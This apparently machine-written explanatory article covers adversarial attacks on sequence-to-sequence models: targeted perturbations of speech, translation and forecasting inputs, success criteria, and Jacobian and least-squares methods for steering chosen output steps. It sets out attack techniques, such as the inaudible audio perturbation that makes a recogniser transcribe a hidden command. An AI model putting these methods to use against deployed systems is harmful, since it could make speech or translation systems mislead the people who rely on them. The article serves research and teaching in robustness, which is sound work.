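# Adversarial attacks on sequence-to-sequence models: targeting each output step and measuring partial success

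## Sequence-to-sequence models and adversarial inputs

A sequence-to-sequence model is a machine-learning model that turns one sequence into another, possibly of a different length. Speech recognisers turn audio into text, translation systems turn a sentence in one language into a sentence in another, and some forecasting systems turn past measurements into predicted ones. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate change to its input, usually a very small one, that makes the output wrong or moves it toward a sequence the attacker has chosen. Researchers call the change a perturbation and the chosen output a target sequence.

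In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech. Their demonstration page of the same name includes two recordings that sound almost identical. DeepSpeech transcribes one as "without the dataset the article is useless" and the other as "okay google browse to evil dot com". The altered recording is the original plus a faint signal. To find that signal, Carlini and Wagner defined a function whose value is small when the model's transcript matches the target transcript and large otherwise. They then adjusted the recording in many small steps to reduce this value, using the model's internal scores as a guide and leaving the model unchanged.

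### Tokens, output steps and scores

Text models work on tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. In the *Machine Translation* chapter of their language processing textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe a Google system that splits "Jet makers feud" into J, et, makers, fe and ud. Vocabularies of 8,000 to 32,000 such pieces are common. An output step is one position in the output sequence. In a text model, each step holds one token.

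Translation systems and many speech recognisers consist of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts the input into vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder uses these to produce the output. An early and influential design, described in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), encoded each input sentence as a single vector of 8,000 numbers. The transformer, now the standard architecture, keeps one vector per input token, and the decoder can access all of them at every output step through a component called cross-attention. Input and output positions therefore need not match. For example, "The green witch arrived" becomes "Llegó la bruja verde" in Spanish, where the first word translates the last English one. An attacker who wants to change one output word cannot assume that the input word in the same position controls it.

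At each output step, the decoder computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking stays the same, and the probabilities add up to one. In Sutskever and colleagues' system, each output step was a choice among 80,000 words, much like an ordinary classification problem with 80,000 labels.

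The steps depend on each other, however. An autoregressive model produces its output one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. If x is the input and y₁ to yₘ are the output tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product over steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x)

The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, and the output stops when the model produces it. The model therefore predicts the output's length as well as its content, and a perturbation can alter both.

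### Choosing the output

The model needs a decoding procedure to turn these probabilities into an output sequence. The simplest is greedy decoding, which appends the most probable token at each step. Jurafsky and Martin show that this can miss a more probable sequence, using a made-up model whose vocabulary holds only "yes", "ok" and the end token. At the first step, "yes" has probability 0.5 and "ok" has 0.4, so greedy decoding picks "yes". The most probable next token is another "yes", at 0.4, so "yes yes" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. But "ok ok" has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

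Checking every possible sequence would take far too long, so most translation systems use beam search. At each step, beam search extends each of the k best partial outputs by every token in the vocabulary, scores each extension by the probability of the whole sequence so far, and keeps the best k. The probability of a longer output is a product of more numbers below one, so it tends to be lower. Many systems therefore divide the logarithm of the probability by the length. Jurafsky and Martin give 5 to 10 as the usual range for k in translation. The gain over greedy decoding (k = 1) can be modest. On BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, five models combined by Sutskever and colleagues scored 33.00 with k = 1, 34.50 with k = 2 and 34.81 with k = 12.

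The choice of decoder matters more to the attacker than those figures might suggest. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs a target token at a given step when that token's logit exceeds all others, given the tokens already produced. Under beam search, a target sequence can have the top-scoring token at every step and still lose to a sequence that began with a less probable word, as "yes yes" loses to "ok ok".

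### Cross-entropy loss and teacher forcing

A loss measures how far a model's output is from a desired one. The usual loss for text is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. It is about 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The losses of all the output steps add up to −log P(y | x), the loss of the whole sequence. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this loss over many examples. An attacker can use the same formula with the target sequence in place of the correct one, and adjust the input instead of the parameters.

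Computing the loss at each output step requires the tokens from earlier steps. If the model supplied its own guesses for these, one early mistake would distort the loss at later steps. Training therefore uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens at each step. An attacker using this method supplies the target tokens instead. In actual use, the model continues from its own earlier output, so a low loss under teacher forcing does not guarantee that it will produce the target sequence.

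### CTC and forecasting

An audio sequence is much longer than its transcript. In their textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) put the average word in natural conversation at about 250 milliseconds, or 25 frames of 10 milliseconds each. Recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper shorten the audio sequence and then use a decoder to write the transcript token by token. DeepSpeech, which Carlini and Wagner attacked, uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC) instead.

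A CTC model outputs a probability distribution over characters for every audio frame. Besides letters and the space, the character set contains a blank, which stands for "no letter here". One label per frame makes up an alignment, and two operations reduce an alignment to text: first merge identical neighbours, then delete the blanks. Take the six-frame alignment

a a b blank blank b

Merging gives a b blank b, and deleting the blank leaves a b b. Merging has to come first, because deleting the blanks first would bring the two b's together, and merging would then leave only one. The blank makes double letters possible. Jurafsky and Martin show that without it, the word "dinner" comes out as "diner".

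Many alignments reduce to the same text. With six frames, for example, 28 alignments reduce to the text a b b. The probability of an alignment is the product of the probabilities of its labels in each frame, and the probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all the alignments that reduce to it. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, which dynamic programming computes without listing every alignment.

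CTC also has a form of greedy decoding, which takes the most probable label in each frame and reduces the result. It is quick but can miss the most probable text. Suppose a clip has two frames, and in each the blank has probability 0.6 and the letter a has 0.4. The most probable alignment is two blanks, at 0.36, and it reduces to an empty transcript. The other three alignments reduce to the letter a and have a total probability of 0.64. Beam search for CTC approximates the total probability of a text by adding the probabilities of alignments that reduce to it.

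CTC also differs from an autoregressive decoder in treating the label in each frame as independent of the labels in all other frames, given the audio. A wrong label in frame 10 therefore does not become part of the history for frame 11, as a wrong token would in an autoregressive model. A perturbation can still affect many frames at once, because the network processes the audio as a whole.

Forecasting models are simpler in that each output step is a number, such as tomorrow's price or the load on a power grid at noon. They have no vocabulary, usually no softmax, and no need to search for the best sequence of tokens. The natural loss is a distance, such as the average squared difference between the forecast and the attacker's target values. A forecast can move halfway to its target, whereas generated text stays the same until the token probabilities shift enough to change which token is chosen.

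### Adversarial examples for classifiers

Researchers developed the basic attack on classifiers, which assign a single label to an input. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls altering an input to change a trained model's prediction an evasion attack, and traces early instances to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. Interest grew after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed how easily image classifiers fail in this way. The paper called the altered inputs adversarial examples.

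Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as a minimisation problem. Given an image x, a classifier f and a wanted label l, find the smallest perturbation r such that

f(x + r) = l

with every pixel still in its valid range. The condition is awkward to work with, because a label gives no sign of progress until it flips. They therefore replaced it with a penalty and minimised

c × |r| + loss(x + r, l)

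where the loss falls as the classifier moves toward label l and the constant c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation counts. Searching over c then yields a small perturbation that still produces the wanted label. With this method they made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, label a whole series of unrelated pictures "ostrich", although the altered pictures looked unchanged to a human viewer.

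Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, whose pixels ranged from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations made for a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

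The direction of the perturbation makes the difference, and the gradient supplies it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list with one entry per input value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. Training computes a gradient with respect to the model's parameters; the attacker uses the same machinery, holds the parameters fixed and differentiates with respect to the input instead. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

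perturbation = ε × sign(gradient of the loss for the correct label)

The attacker changes every input value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. To make the model predict a chosen label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and changes each value in the direction that lowers it. Stronger attacks take many small steps, repeating the calculation at each one.

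Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why such small changes suffice. In a purely linear model, the score is the sum of n input values, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the score by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.5, the shift is 0.05 for an input of 10 values and 50 for an input of 10,000. One second of speech at 16,000 samples per second has even more values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and their tests on digit images were consistent with this. With ε = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

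In this method, ε limits the change to any single input value. Other kinds of input need other measures of perturbation size. For audio, Carlini and Wagner compare the peak loudness of the perturbation with that of the recording, in decibels. An attacker who alters text can count the words changed.

An attacker needs knowledge of the model to compute its gradient. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Black-box attackers can query the model repeatedly to estimate how to change an input, or build an adversarial example on their own model and hope that it transfers. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples do transfer, but unevenly. Examples made for one small digit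 classifier caused a second one to err 20.3% of the time, compared with 6.6% in the reverse direction. Somewhat larger random noise caused no errors in either classifier.

Attacks differ in aim as well as in access to the model. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the output the attacker chose. Both aims are easy to state for a classifier because there is only one label to check.

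Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, noted that, as far as they knew, all earlier work on crafting such inputs for neural networks had dealt with classifiers, mostly in computer vision. They restated the problem for models that output sequences: find the smallest perturbation z for which

‖f(x + z) − y*‖ < Δ

Here y* is the target sequence, the double bars denote the distance between the model's output and that target, and Δ is the error the attacker will accept. The classifier version has no Δ because a single label either matches the target or does not.

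## What the attacker can ask for, from any error to an exact output

An attack succeeds if the model's output is one the attacker will accept. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, any of 999 labels counts as success in an untargeted attack, and only one does in a targeted attack. Sequences allow many goals in between. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) found no standard set of goals for attacks on sequence-to-sequence text models. It separates untargeted attacks, which degrade the output as much as possible, from five kinds of targeted attack. The mildest kind changes one chosen output token to any other token.

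The choice of goal matters because some errors do more harm than others. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) cites a case in which Facebook's system translated the Arabic for "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The paper notes that translating it as "fish bicycle" would have been far less damaging.

### Six goals

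Suppose a model currently outputs "the bank will open its doors at nine on monday", and every output has exactly ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000. For each of six goals, the table gives an example output that meets the goal and the number of possible outputs that do.

| Goal | An acceptable output | Acceptable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | the bank will open its doors at ten on monday | 10⁴⁰ − 1 |
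| A change at every position | officials say most shops stay closed until further notice today | about 99.9% of 10⁴⁰ |
| The keyword "closed" anywhere | the bank will keep its doors closed all day monday | about 10³⁷ |
| "no" and "branch" at positions 1 and 2 | no branch has enough cash to serve every customer today | 10³² |
| The opening "no branch", with the rest preserved | no branch will open its doors at nine on monday | 1 |
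| One exact sequence | please send all your savings to this new account today | 1 |

Each of the ten output positions can hold any of 10,000 words, so there are 10,000¹⁰ = 10⁴⁰ possible outputs. If the attacker wants every position to change, 9,999 words are allowed at each one, and about 99.9% of outputs qualify (0.9999¹⁰ ≈ 0.999). The same share of outputs avoid a particular word altogether, so the other 0.1%, about 10³⁷ outputs, contain it at least once. If the attacker fixes the words at two positions, the other eight are free, which leaves 10,000⁸ = 10³² outputs.

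Researchers have pursued all of these goals. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), an attack on an image-captioning model succeeds only if the caption contains every chosen keyword. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", a slightly altered picture of a cake received the caption "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee". *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019) also requires the chosen words to appear in chosen positions, but leaves the other positions free. *Audio Adversarial Examples* pursues the exact-sequence goal, with the attacker choosing the whole transcript.

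Requiring the rest of the output to stay the same is much stricter than leaving it free. If the output must start with "no branch" and the other eight positions are free, 10³² outputs are acceptable. Requiring the original words in those eight positions leaves only one. Allowing at most one wrong word among the eight raises the number to 79,993. One attack in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) aimed to change the second word of a caption to "dog" and keep all the others. Such attacks often cause collateral change, which is change at output steps that the attacker wanted to leave alone. Ebrahimi and colleagues misspelled the German word for "psychotherapist" so that the English translation would have "psychopath" in place of "therapist". The attack succeeded, but it also changed "wizard maker" earlier in the sentence to "brick maker".

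### Why the counts do not measure difficulty

The counts in the last column of the table do not reliably show how difficult an attack is. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, argued that a targeted attack on a sequence model is hard because it must find one output among an enormous number. But on one set of news sentences, their attack placed a randomly chosen keyword in the model's summary in 99.8% of cases, and changed every position of the summary in 86.0%.

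The count gives equal weight to all 10⁴⁰ sequences, but nearly all of them are strings like "nine its doors monday its", which a trained model would almost never produce. The attacker's task is easier when the goal accepts some sequences that the model might plausibly produce. The last two goals in the table each accept only one sequence, but "no branch will open its doors at nine on monday" keeps eight words of the current output, while the sentence about savings keeps none.

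The effect can be large when the sets are the same size. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to replace one word of a translation with one they chose. When they chose the model's 100th most likely word at that point instead of its second most likely, the success rate fell more than tenfold.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied which single tokens an attacker can make a language model produce next. For short passages of Wikipedia text, they searched for up to ten tokens to put in front that would make Falcon-7b continue the passage with a given target token, and counted only that exact token as a success. The search succeeded for 97% of targets when the target was the token that really came next in the passage, 89% when it was among the model's 75 most likely tokens, and 46% when they drew it uniformly from the model's whole likelihood ranking.

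Initial probability is not a reliable measure of difficulty either. Among the targets the search reached, unlikely tokens needed about as many added tokens as likely ones, and some of the least likely needed four or fewer. A failed search also doesn't prove that no suitable prefix exists.

If every output that meets goal A also meets goal B, any perturbation that achieves A also achieves B, so the smallest perturbation for B is no larger than the smallest for A. For example, an output that begins "no branch" contains the keyword "branch", and an output with that keyword differs from the original, so those three goals have a definite order. Changing every position and including the keyword "closed" anywhere have no such order, because some outputs meet only the first goal and others meet only the second.

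For the smallest sets of acceptable outputs, there may be no input that works. Cheng and colleagues state that sequence-to-sequence models cannot generate some sentences. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved nearly the opposite for a common type of transformer, which normalises the values entering each layer. For any output, some input produces it, however the model was trained. But their theorem applies when the input embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, can take any values. It does not cover inputs made of real words or output generated one token at a time, and it gives no way to find the input or keep it close to the original. It therefore does not settle whether an attack on text can produce any chosen output.

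### A tolerance for numerical outputs

Forecasts need a different kind of set, because a number hardly ever equals its target exactly. Papernot and colleagues look for the smallest perturbation z with ‖f(x + z) − y*‖ < Δ, so they accept every output closer than Δ to the target y*. The formulation doesn't specify the distance measure or Δ. They illustrated it with one ten-step example and left a quantitative evaluation to future work.

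If Δ is too large, the attack can succeed without changing the input. Suppose that the attacker wants to raise step 5 of a ten-step forecast by 1.0 and leave the other nine steps alone. The current output is then at distance 1.0 from the target, whether distance is Euclidean, the sum of the absolute differences or the largest single difference, because only one difference is not zero. If Δ is 1.05, the unattacked output already meets the condition, so the smallest sufficient perturbation is zero.

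Setting Δ just below the starting distance hardly helps, because at Δ = 0.95, raising step 5 by 0.06 is enough. At Δ = 0.5, the attacker has to cover more than half the distance to the target, but under the Euclidean measure, an output that gets step 5 exactly right and shifts each of the other nine steps by 0.16 also passes. The same Δ can be strict for one target and lax for another. If the attacker wanted all ten steps to rise by 1.0, the starting Euclidean distance would be about 3.16, and Δ = 1.05 would require a typical remaining error of at most about 0.33 per step.

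The attacker should therefore set a tolerance for each step,

|f(x + z)ⱼ − y*ⱼ| < Δⱼ for every step j that matters

or at least choose a single Δ well below the starting distance. Separate tolerances are better when only a few steps should move. With 0.1 at step 5 and 0.2 elsewhere, for example, the attacker states how much of the wanted change must happen and how much collateral change is acceptable. A single Δ mixes the two.

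In more recent work on forecasting, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, instead fix the maximum size of the perturbation and bring the forecast as close to the target as they can. This removes the need for Δ, but the final distance is hard to interpret without the starting distance. On one standard dataset, their attack reduced the mean absolute error of the forecasting model PatchTST, measured against the target, only from 0.420 to 0.340. On weather data, the error fell from 0.216 to 0.086, a much larger proportional drop.

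In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score an attack by dividing the reduction in the forecast's distance from the target by the initial distance, so an unchanged forecast scores 0 and an exact hit scores about 1. This score suits one of their targets, "local offsetting", which shifts selected steps of the forecast and leaves the others unchanged, as in the example with step 5.

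Text attacks can go wrong in the same way. In one of their attacks, Ebrahimi and colleagues try to remove a word from a translation and keep everything else. Their ideal output is the original translation T with a placeholder instead of the word. They count the attack as successful if

BLEU(T, attacked output) / BLEU(T, ideal output) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that they vary. But the unattacked translation has the highest possible BLEU score against itself. It passes for any α up to 1, with the word still in place. The formula needs a second condition, that the word has gone.

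### Shifted phrases, synonyms and lengths

Definitions that refer to positions are sensitive to shifts. If the ten-word sentence about the bank becomes "yes the bank will open its doors at nine on monday", the attack has changed the word at every position but left the message intact. A shift can also make an attack seem less successful than it was. An attacker who wants an output to begin "send the money today" and gets "please send the money today" has matched none of the four positions.

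This affects published results. Cheng and colleagues describe one of their goals as an output that shares no words with the original, but they test whether the words differ at each position. They count as a success a summary that changed from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", even though "the world" appears in both, four places earlier in the new summary.

An attack that makes the right change to a forecast at slightly the wrong time can leave it further from the target than no attack would. Suppose the original forecast is flat and the target adds a spike of 1.0 at step 5. The original is at Euclidean distance 1.0 from the target. A forecast with the same spike at step 6 is wrong at two steps, so its distance is 1.41. Setting a tolerance for each step does not solve this, since both forecasts fail at step 5. An attacker who cares about the spike but not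 its exact timing has to accept several targets, one for each permitted time.

Synonyms cause both false successes and false failures. If "begin" replaces "start" in a translation, the attack meets the "any change" goal without causing an error. If the attacker wants the keyword "closed" and the model outputs "the bank will keep its doors shut all day monday", the attack counts as a failure even though the reader gets the intended message. A success test can avoid both problems by accepting or excluding a list of words instead of one.

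Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, do this for attacks that try to remove a word's translation from the output. They look up the source word in a bilingual dictionary and require all its listed translations to be absent. Otherwise an attack on the word "working" could count as successful after swapping one valid Chinese translation for another. In the ten-word example, excluding five words instead of one only lowers the share of acceptable sequences from 99.9% to 99.5%, though it may make the attack considerably harder.

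The attack's goal should account for output length. An empty output shares no word with the original at any position, so a goal of changing every position should include a minimum length. An output can also match an exact target word for word and then continue past it. Counting the end-of-sequence token as an output step rules this out, because a ten-word target then has eleven steps and the model must output that token at the eleventh.

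An attacker may need to add only one word. "Do not send your savings" reverses the instruction but still contains the keywords "send" and "savings". In *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), attacks that inserted one negation word into the transcript of a spoken command succeeded every time, in both English and German. A position-by-position comparison would count almost everything after the inserted word as changed, while word error rate, which divides the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words by the length of the reference text, would count one insertion.

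## Finding which input steps move which output steps

An attacker who wants to raise only step 5 of a ten-step output needs to know which inputs step 5 depends on. The gradient of a loss combines each input value's effects on all the output steps, so it does not isolate the effect on step 5. An input that raises the loss through step 5 and lowers it equally through step 8 has a gradient of zero, even though changing it would move both steps.

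The Jacobian keeps these effects separate. It is a table of derivatives with a row for each input step i and a column for each output step j:

J[i,j] = ∂y(j)/∂x(i)

If J[4,5] is 2, raising input step 4 by 0.01 raises output step 5 by about 0.02. If it is −2, output step 5 falls by about 0.02. When each step holds several values, each entry becomes a small table.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, first used the Jacobian to attack image classifiers, whose outputs are class scores. Their attack picked pixels whose change would raise the target class's score and lower the combined score of the other classes, changed those pixels, recalculated the Jacobian and repeated. It made a digit-reading network output a chosen wrong digit 97.1% of the time, and altered 4% of the pixels on average. The method required a network without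 loops, so Papernot and colleagues adapted it a year later for recurrent networks, which contain a loop.

### Unfolding a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a hidden state h from each step to the next. With a single hidden neuron, it computes

h(t) = tanh(a × h(t−1) + u × x(t) + b)

y(t) = v × h(t) + c

a, u, v, b and c are numbers set during training, and the function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The loop is in the first line, where h depends on its own earlier value.

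The chain rule gives the derivative of nested functions by multiplying the derivatives of the individual functions. It needs a first and a last function, which a loop doesn't have. Papernot and colleagues therefore unfold the network into a separate copy of the hidden neuron for each time step, with all copies sharing the same weights. A network that reads ten steps becomes an ordinary ten-layer network that takes one new input at each layer.

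Consider the effect of x(2) on y(4). It travels from x(2) to h(2), then through h(3) and h(4) to y(4). The slope of tanh at a point where its output is h equals 1 − h², so

∂y(4)/∂x(2) = v × a(1 − h(4)²) × a(1 − h(3)²) × u(1 − h(2)²)

Each additional step between input and output adds one more factor of the form a(1 − h²).

The hidden states appear in the formula, so the Jacobian differs from one input sequence to another. If h(3) is 0, its factor is a. If h(3) is 0.9, the factor is 0.19a, so less than a fifth as much of the effect gets through. An attacker has to calculate the Jacobian for the sequence under attack.

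Long products also tend to shrink or grow. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) analysed this as a problem for training, but it also applies to attacks. Since 1 − h² is never more than 1, the influence of an input fades with time whenever a lies between −1 and 1. At a = 0.8, at most 11% remains after ten steps. Influence can grow only if a is outside that range. In a network with many hidden neurons, a is a matrix, and the size of its largest eigenvalue takes the place of |a|.

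The best place to perturb an input depends on how fast an input step's influence fades with distance. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that this influence falls exponentially in a layer of many modern recurrent designs, including Mamba. They also trained several models to classify images presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels, and added random noise to 32 of the pixels. Noise in the last 32 reduced Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, whereas noise in the first 32 reduced it only to 65.8%. A transformer was more sensitive to noise at the beginning, which reduced its accuracy from 58.0% to 44.7%, than to noise at the end, which reduced it to 53.5%.

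Influence also fades with distance in transformer language models, but much more slowly than in Mamba. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, found that it falls roughly as a power of the distance, with an exponent of one half to two thirds. Doubling the distance reduces influence by only about 30% to 37%. Between a fifth and a third of the total influence came from tokens more than 512 positions back. An attacker who perturbs only the most recent inputs would lose little influence over Mamba's output but a good deal over the output of these models.

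### Reading down a column

To move output step j, Papernot and colleagues look for input steps with large absolute values in column j of the Jacobian and small ones in the other columns. These inputs strongly affect step j and have little effect on other output steps. The rule sets no threshold for "large" or "small".

A three-step network without the tanh function shows how it works. Let

h(t) = 0.5 × h(t−1) + x(t) and y(t) = h(t)

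with h(0) = 0. Writing out the steps gives

y(1) = x(1)

y(2) = 0.5x(1) + x(2)

y(3) = 0.25x(1) + 0.5x(2) + x(3)

The Jacobian contains the coefficients:

| | y(1) | y(2) | y(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x(2) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x(3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker wants to raise y(2) by 1 and leave y(1) and y(3) as they are. In the middle column, x(2) has the largest entry. x(1) has half as much effect on y(2), and it changes y(1) twice as much as it changes y(2). The rule therefore selects x(2). Raising x(2) by 1 raises y(2) by 1, but also raises y(3) by 0.5.

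The perturbation (0, 1, −0.5) changes the outputs by (0, 1, 0), exactly as wanted. Lowering x(3) by 0.5 cancels the effect of x(2) on the later output. The rule would never select x(3), because its entry in the middle column is zero. An input with no effect on the wanted step can still be useful for cancelling unwanted changes to other steps, but the wanted step's column doesn't show this.

The table contains zeros because the network reads from left to right. It computes y(1) before x(2) arrives, so x(2) cannot affect y(1). In general, J[i,j] = 0 whenever i is greater than j. To change only the first output step, the attacker has to change the first input step and then use later inputs to cancel the effects on later outputs. The last output step is easier to change alone because no outputs follow it.

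Language models that generate text from left to right have the same zeros, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Translation systems with a separate encoder usually do not, because cross-attention lets every output word, including the first, draw on the whole input sentence.

### Solving for all the steps at once

The attacker can find the cancelling change by treating all output steps together. Let d(j) = y*(j) − f(x)(j) be the change wanted at output step j, including a zero for every step that should stay put. If z(i) is the change to input step i, the Jacobian predicts that output step j will move by the sum over i of J[i,j] × z(i). Least squares chooses z to minimise

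Σⱼ (Σᵢ J[i,j] × z(i) − d(j))²

For d = (0, 1, 0), the solution in the three-step network is (0, 1, −0.5), with no error left.

The attacker can also add a penalty on the size of the perturbation, λ × Σᵢ z(i)². With λ = 0.1, the solution becomes about (0.04, 0.87, −0.41), which raises y(2) by 0.89 and each of the other outputs by 0.04. This perturbation is less accurate than the one found without the penalty, but about 14% smaller in Euclidean length.

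Choosing inputs one at a time can also reach the exact solution, provided the attacker judges each choice by its effect on every output and revises earlier choices. If the attacker changes only x(2), the best change is 0.8, a compromise between raising y(2) and disturbing y(3). The best change to x(3) is then −0.4, which lets the attacker increase the change to x(2) to 0.96. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining error in y(2), so a single pass that never revises an input leaves some error.

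The attack in the 2015 paper on image classifiers had a similar difficulty. Very few single pixels both raised the wanted class and lowered the others, so the attack chose pixels in pairs. In the paper's example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the wanted class, but its derivative for the other classes combined is 0.1 when it should be negative. A second pixel has derivatives of −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one condition, but together they have 4.5 and −5.9 and meet both. Larger groups would offer more ways to compensate, but there are many more of them to search. An image of 784 pixels has about 307,000 pairs and 80 million groups of three. Least squares avoids this search because it solves for every input in one calculation.

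Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, applied the joint approach to classifiers that assign several labels to one image. Their attacker wants to change some labels and keep others fixed, much like an attacker who targets a few output steps. One of their methods replaces the classifier with its linear approximation, solves for a perturbation using all the specified labels together, applies it and repeats. They warn that the process may never converge, so they cap the number of iterations and keep the perturbation that meets the most conditions. The same algebra applies when the outputs are time steps instead of labels.

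An exact solution may not exist. If a step's three output values are all computed from one hidden neuron, as v₁h, v₂h and v₃h, they can only change in fixed proportion. No perturbation can raise the first without changing the others, unless v₂ and v₃ are zero. When there is no exact solution, least squares finds the perturbation that comes closest to the desired change, and the remaining error indicates how much unintended change to expect.

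The joint solution also assumes that the attacker has the whole input sequence, which someone altering a live signal does not. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin, 2020) calculates the change at each step from the current input and hidden state, without using future inputs. Earlier perturbations affect the calculation because they have already changed the hidden state. The paper tests this only on classifiers, where a single final label matters. In the three-step example, a live attacker could still raise x(2) by 1 and then lower x(3) by 0.5 when it arrives, but could no longer change x(1).

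### What the table costs to compute

Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating derivatives in a neural network, starts from one output value and gives its derivative with respect to every input. Each backward pass therefore fills one column of the Jacobian. An attacker who only wants to know which inputs affect a single output value needs one pass, but checking for unintended changes at every other step takes an additional pass for each output value at those steps.

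The difference is large in language models, where thousands of numbers describe each position. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full table by running a single backward pass from one chosen quantity, such as the logit of a particular word. The paper uses the result to explain predictions, not to attack them. When Llama 3.2 translated a passage of Dante, the prediction of "world" depended mainly on the Italian word "mondo". Where the passage had no word-for-word equivalent, the prediction depended on several source words together. An attacker looking for the input word behind an output word might find a single word in the first case and a whole phrase in the second.

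### Which way to push

Once the attacker has chosen input step i to move output step j, the next thing to settle is whether to raise or lower it. Papernot and colleagues give the direction as

sgn(J[i,j]) × sgn(y*ᵢ)

where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The subscript on y* should be j, because y* is a sequence of output steps. Correcting it leaves a more serious problem.

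The first factor, the sign of the Jacobian entry, is right. When the entry is negative, raising the input lowers the output, and multiplying by the sign accounts for that. The second factor, the sign of the target, can move the output the wrong way. It raises the output whenever the target is positive, even if the output is already above the target. If the current output is 0.8 and the attacker wants 0.3, the formula pushes the output above 0.8.

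The sign that matters is that of the remaining difference:

sgn(J[i,j]) × sgn(y*(j) − f(x)(j))

For a current output of 0.8 and a target of 0.3, the difference is −0.5, so the output correctly moves down. The printed formula fails whenever the current output has the same sign as the target and is further from zero. It also fails when the target is zero, because it then gives no direction.

A sign also doesn't show how much to change the input. If J[i,j] is 2, lowering the output by 0.5 requires an input change of about −0.25. Least squares gives both the direction and the size of the change because it uses the differences d(j).

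The slip probably did little harm in the paper's own experiment. Papernot and colleagues drew their output values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, then altered them to depend on the inputs. For an output of 0.01 and a target of 0.3, both formulas raise the output. But for a forecast of electricity demand, where every value is positive and far from zero, the printed formula would raise the forecast even when the attacker wanted to lower it.

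### The evidence from 2016

Papernot and colleagues reported two experiments, but gave success figures only for the one on a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The attack took a word, used the Jacobian to find which direction to move its embedding, and substituted the dictionary word that best matched that direction. It repeated this with other words until the label changed. On 2,000 training reviews with an average length of 71 words, the attack changed the label every time and replaced about nine words per review. The substitutes could be clumsy. For example, one negative review became positive when "Excellent" replaced the "I" in "I wouldn't rent this one". The experiment shows that the Jacobian can guide changes to real text. It does not test whether an attacker can change one output step without changing the others, because the classifier outputs only one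 label.

The second experiment used sequences as outputs. The team generated 100 pairs of input and output sequences, each ten steps long, with five values per input step and three per output step. They made certain output steps depend strongly on the input one or two steps earlier, and trained a small recurrent network on the pairs. The Jacobian of such a network has 50 × 30 = 1,500 entries, of which 675 must be zero because an output step cannot depend on later input steps.

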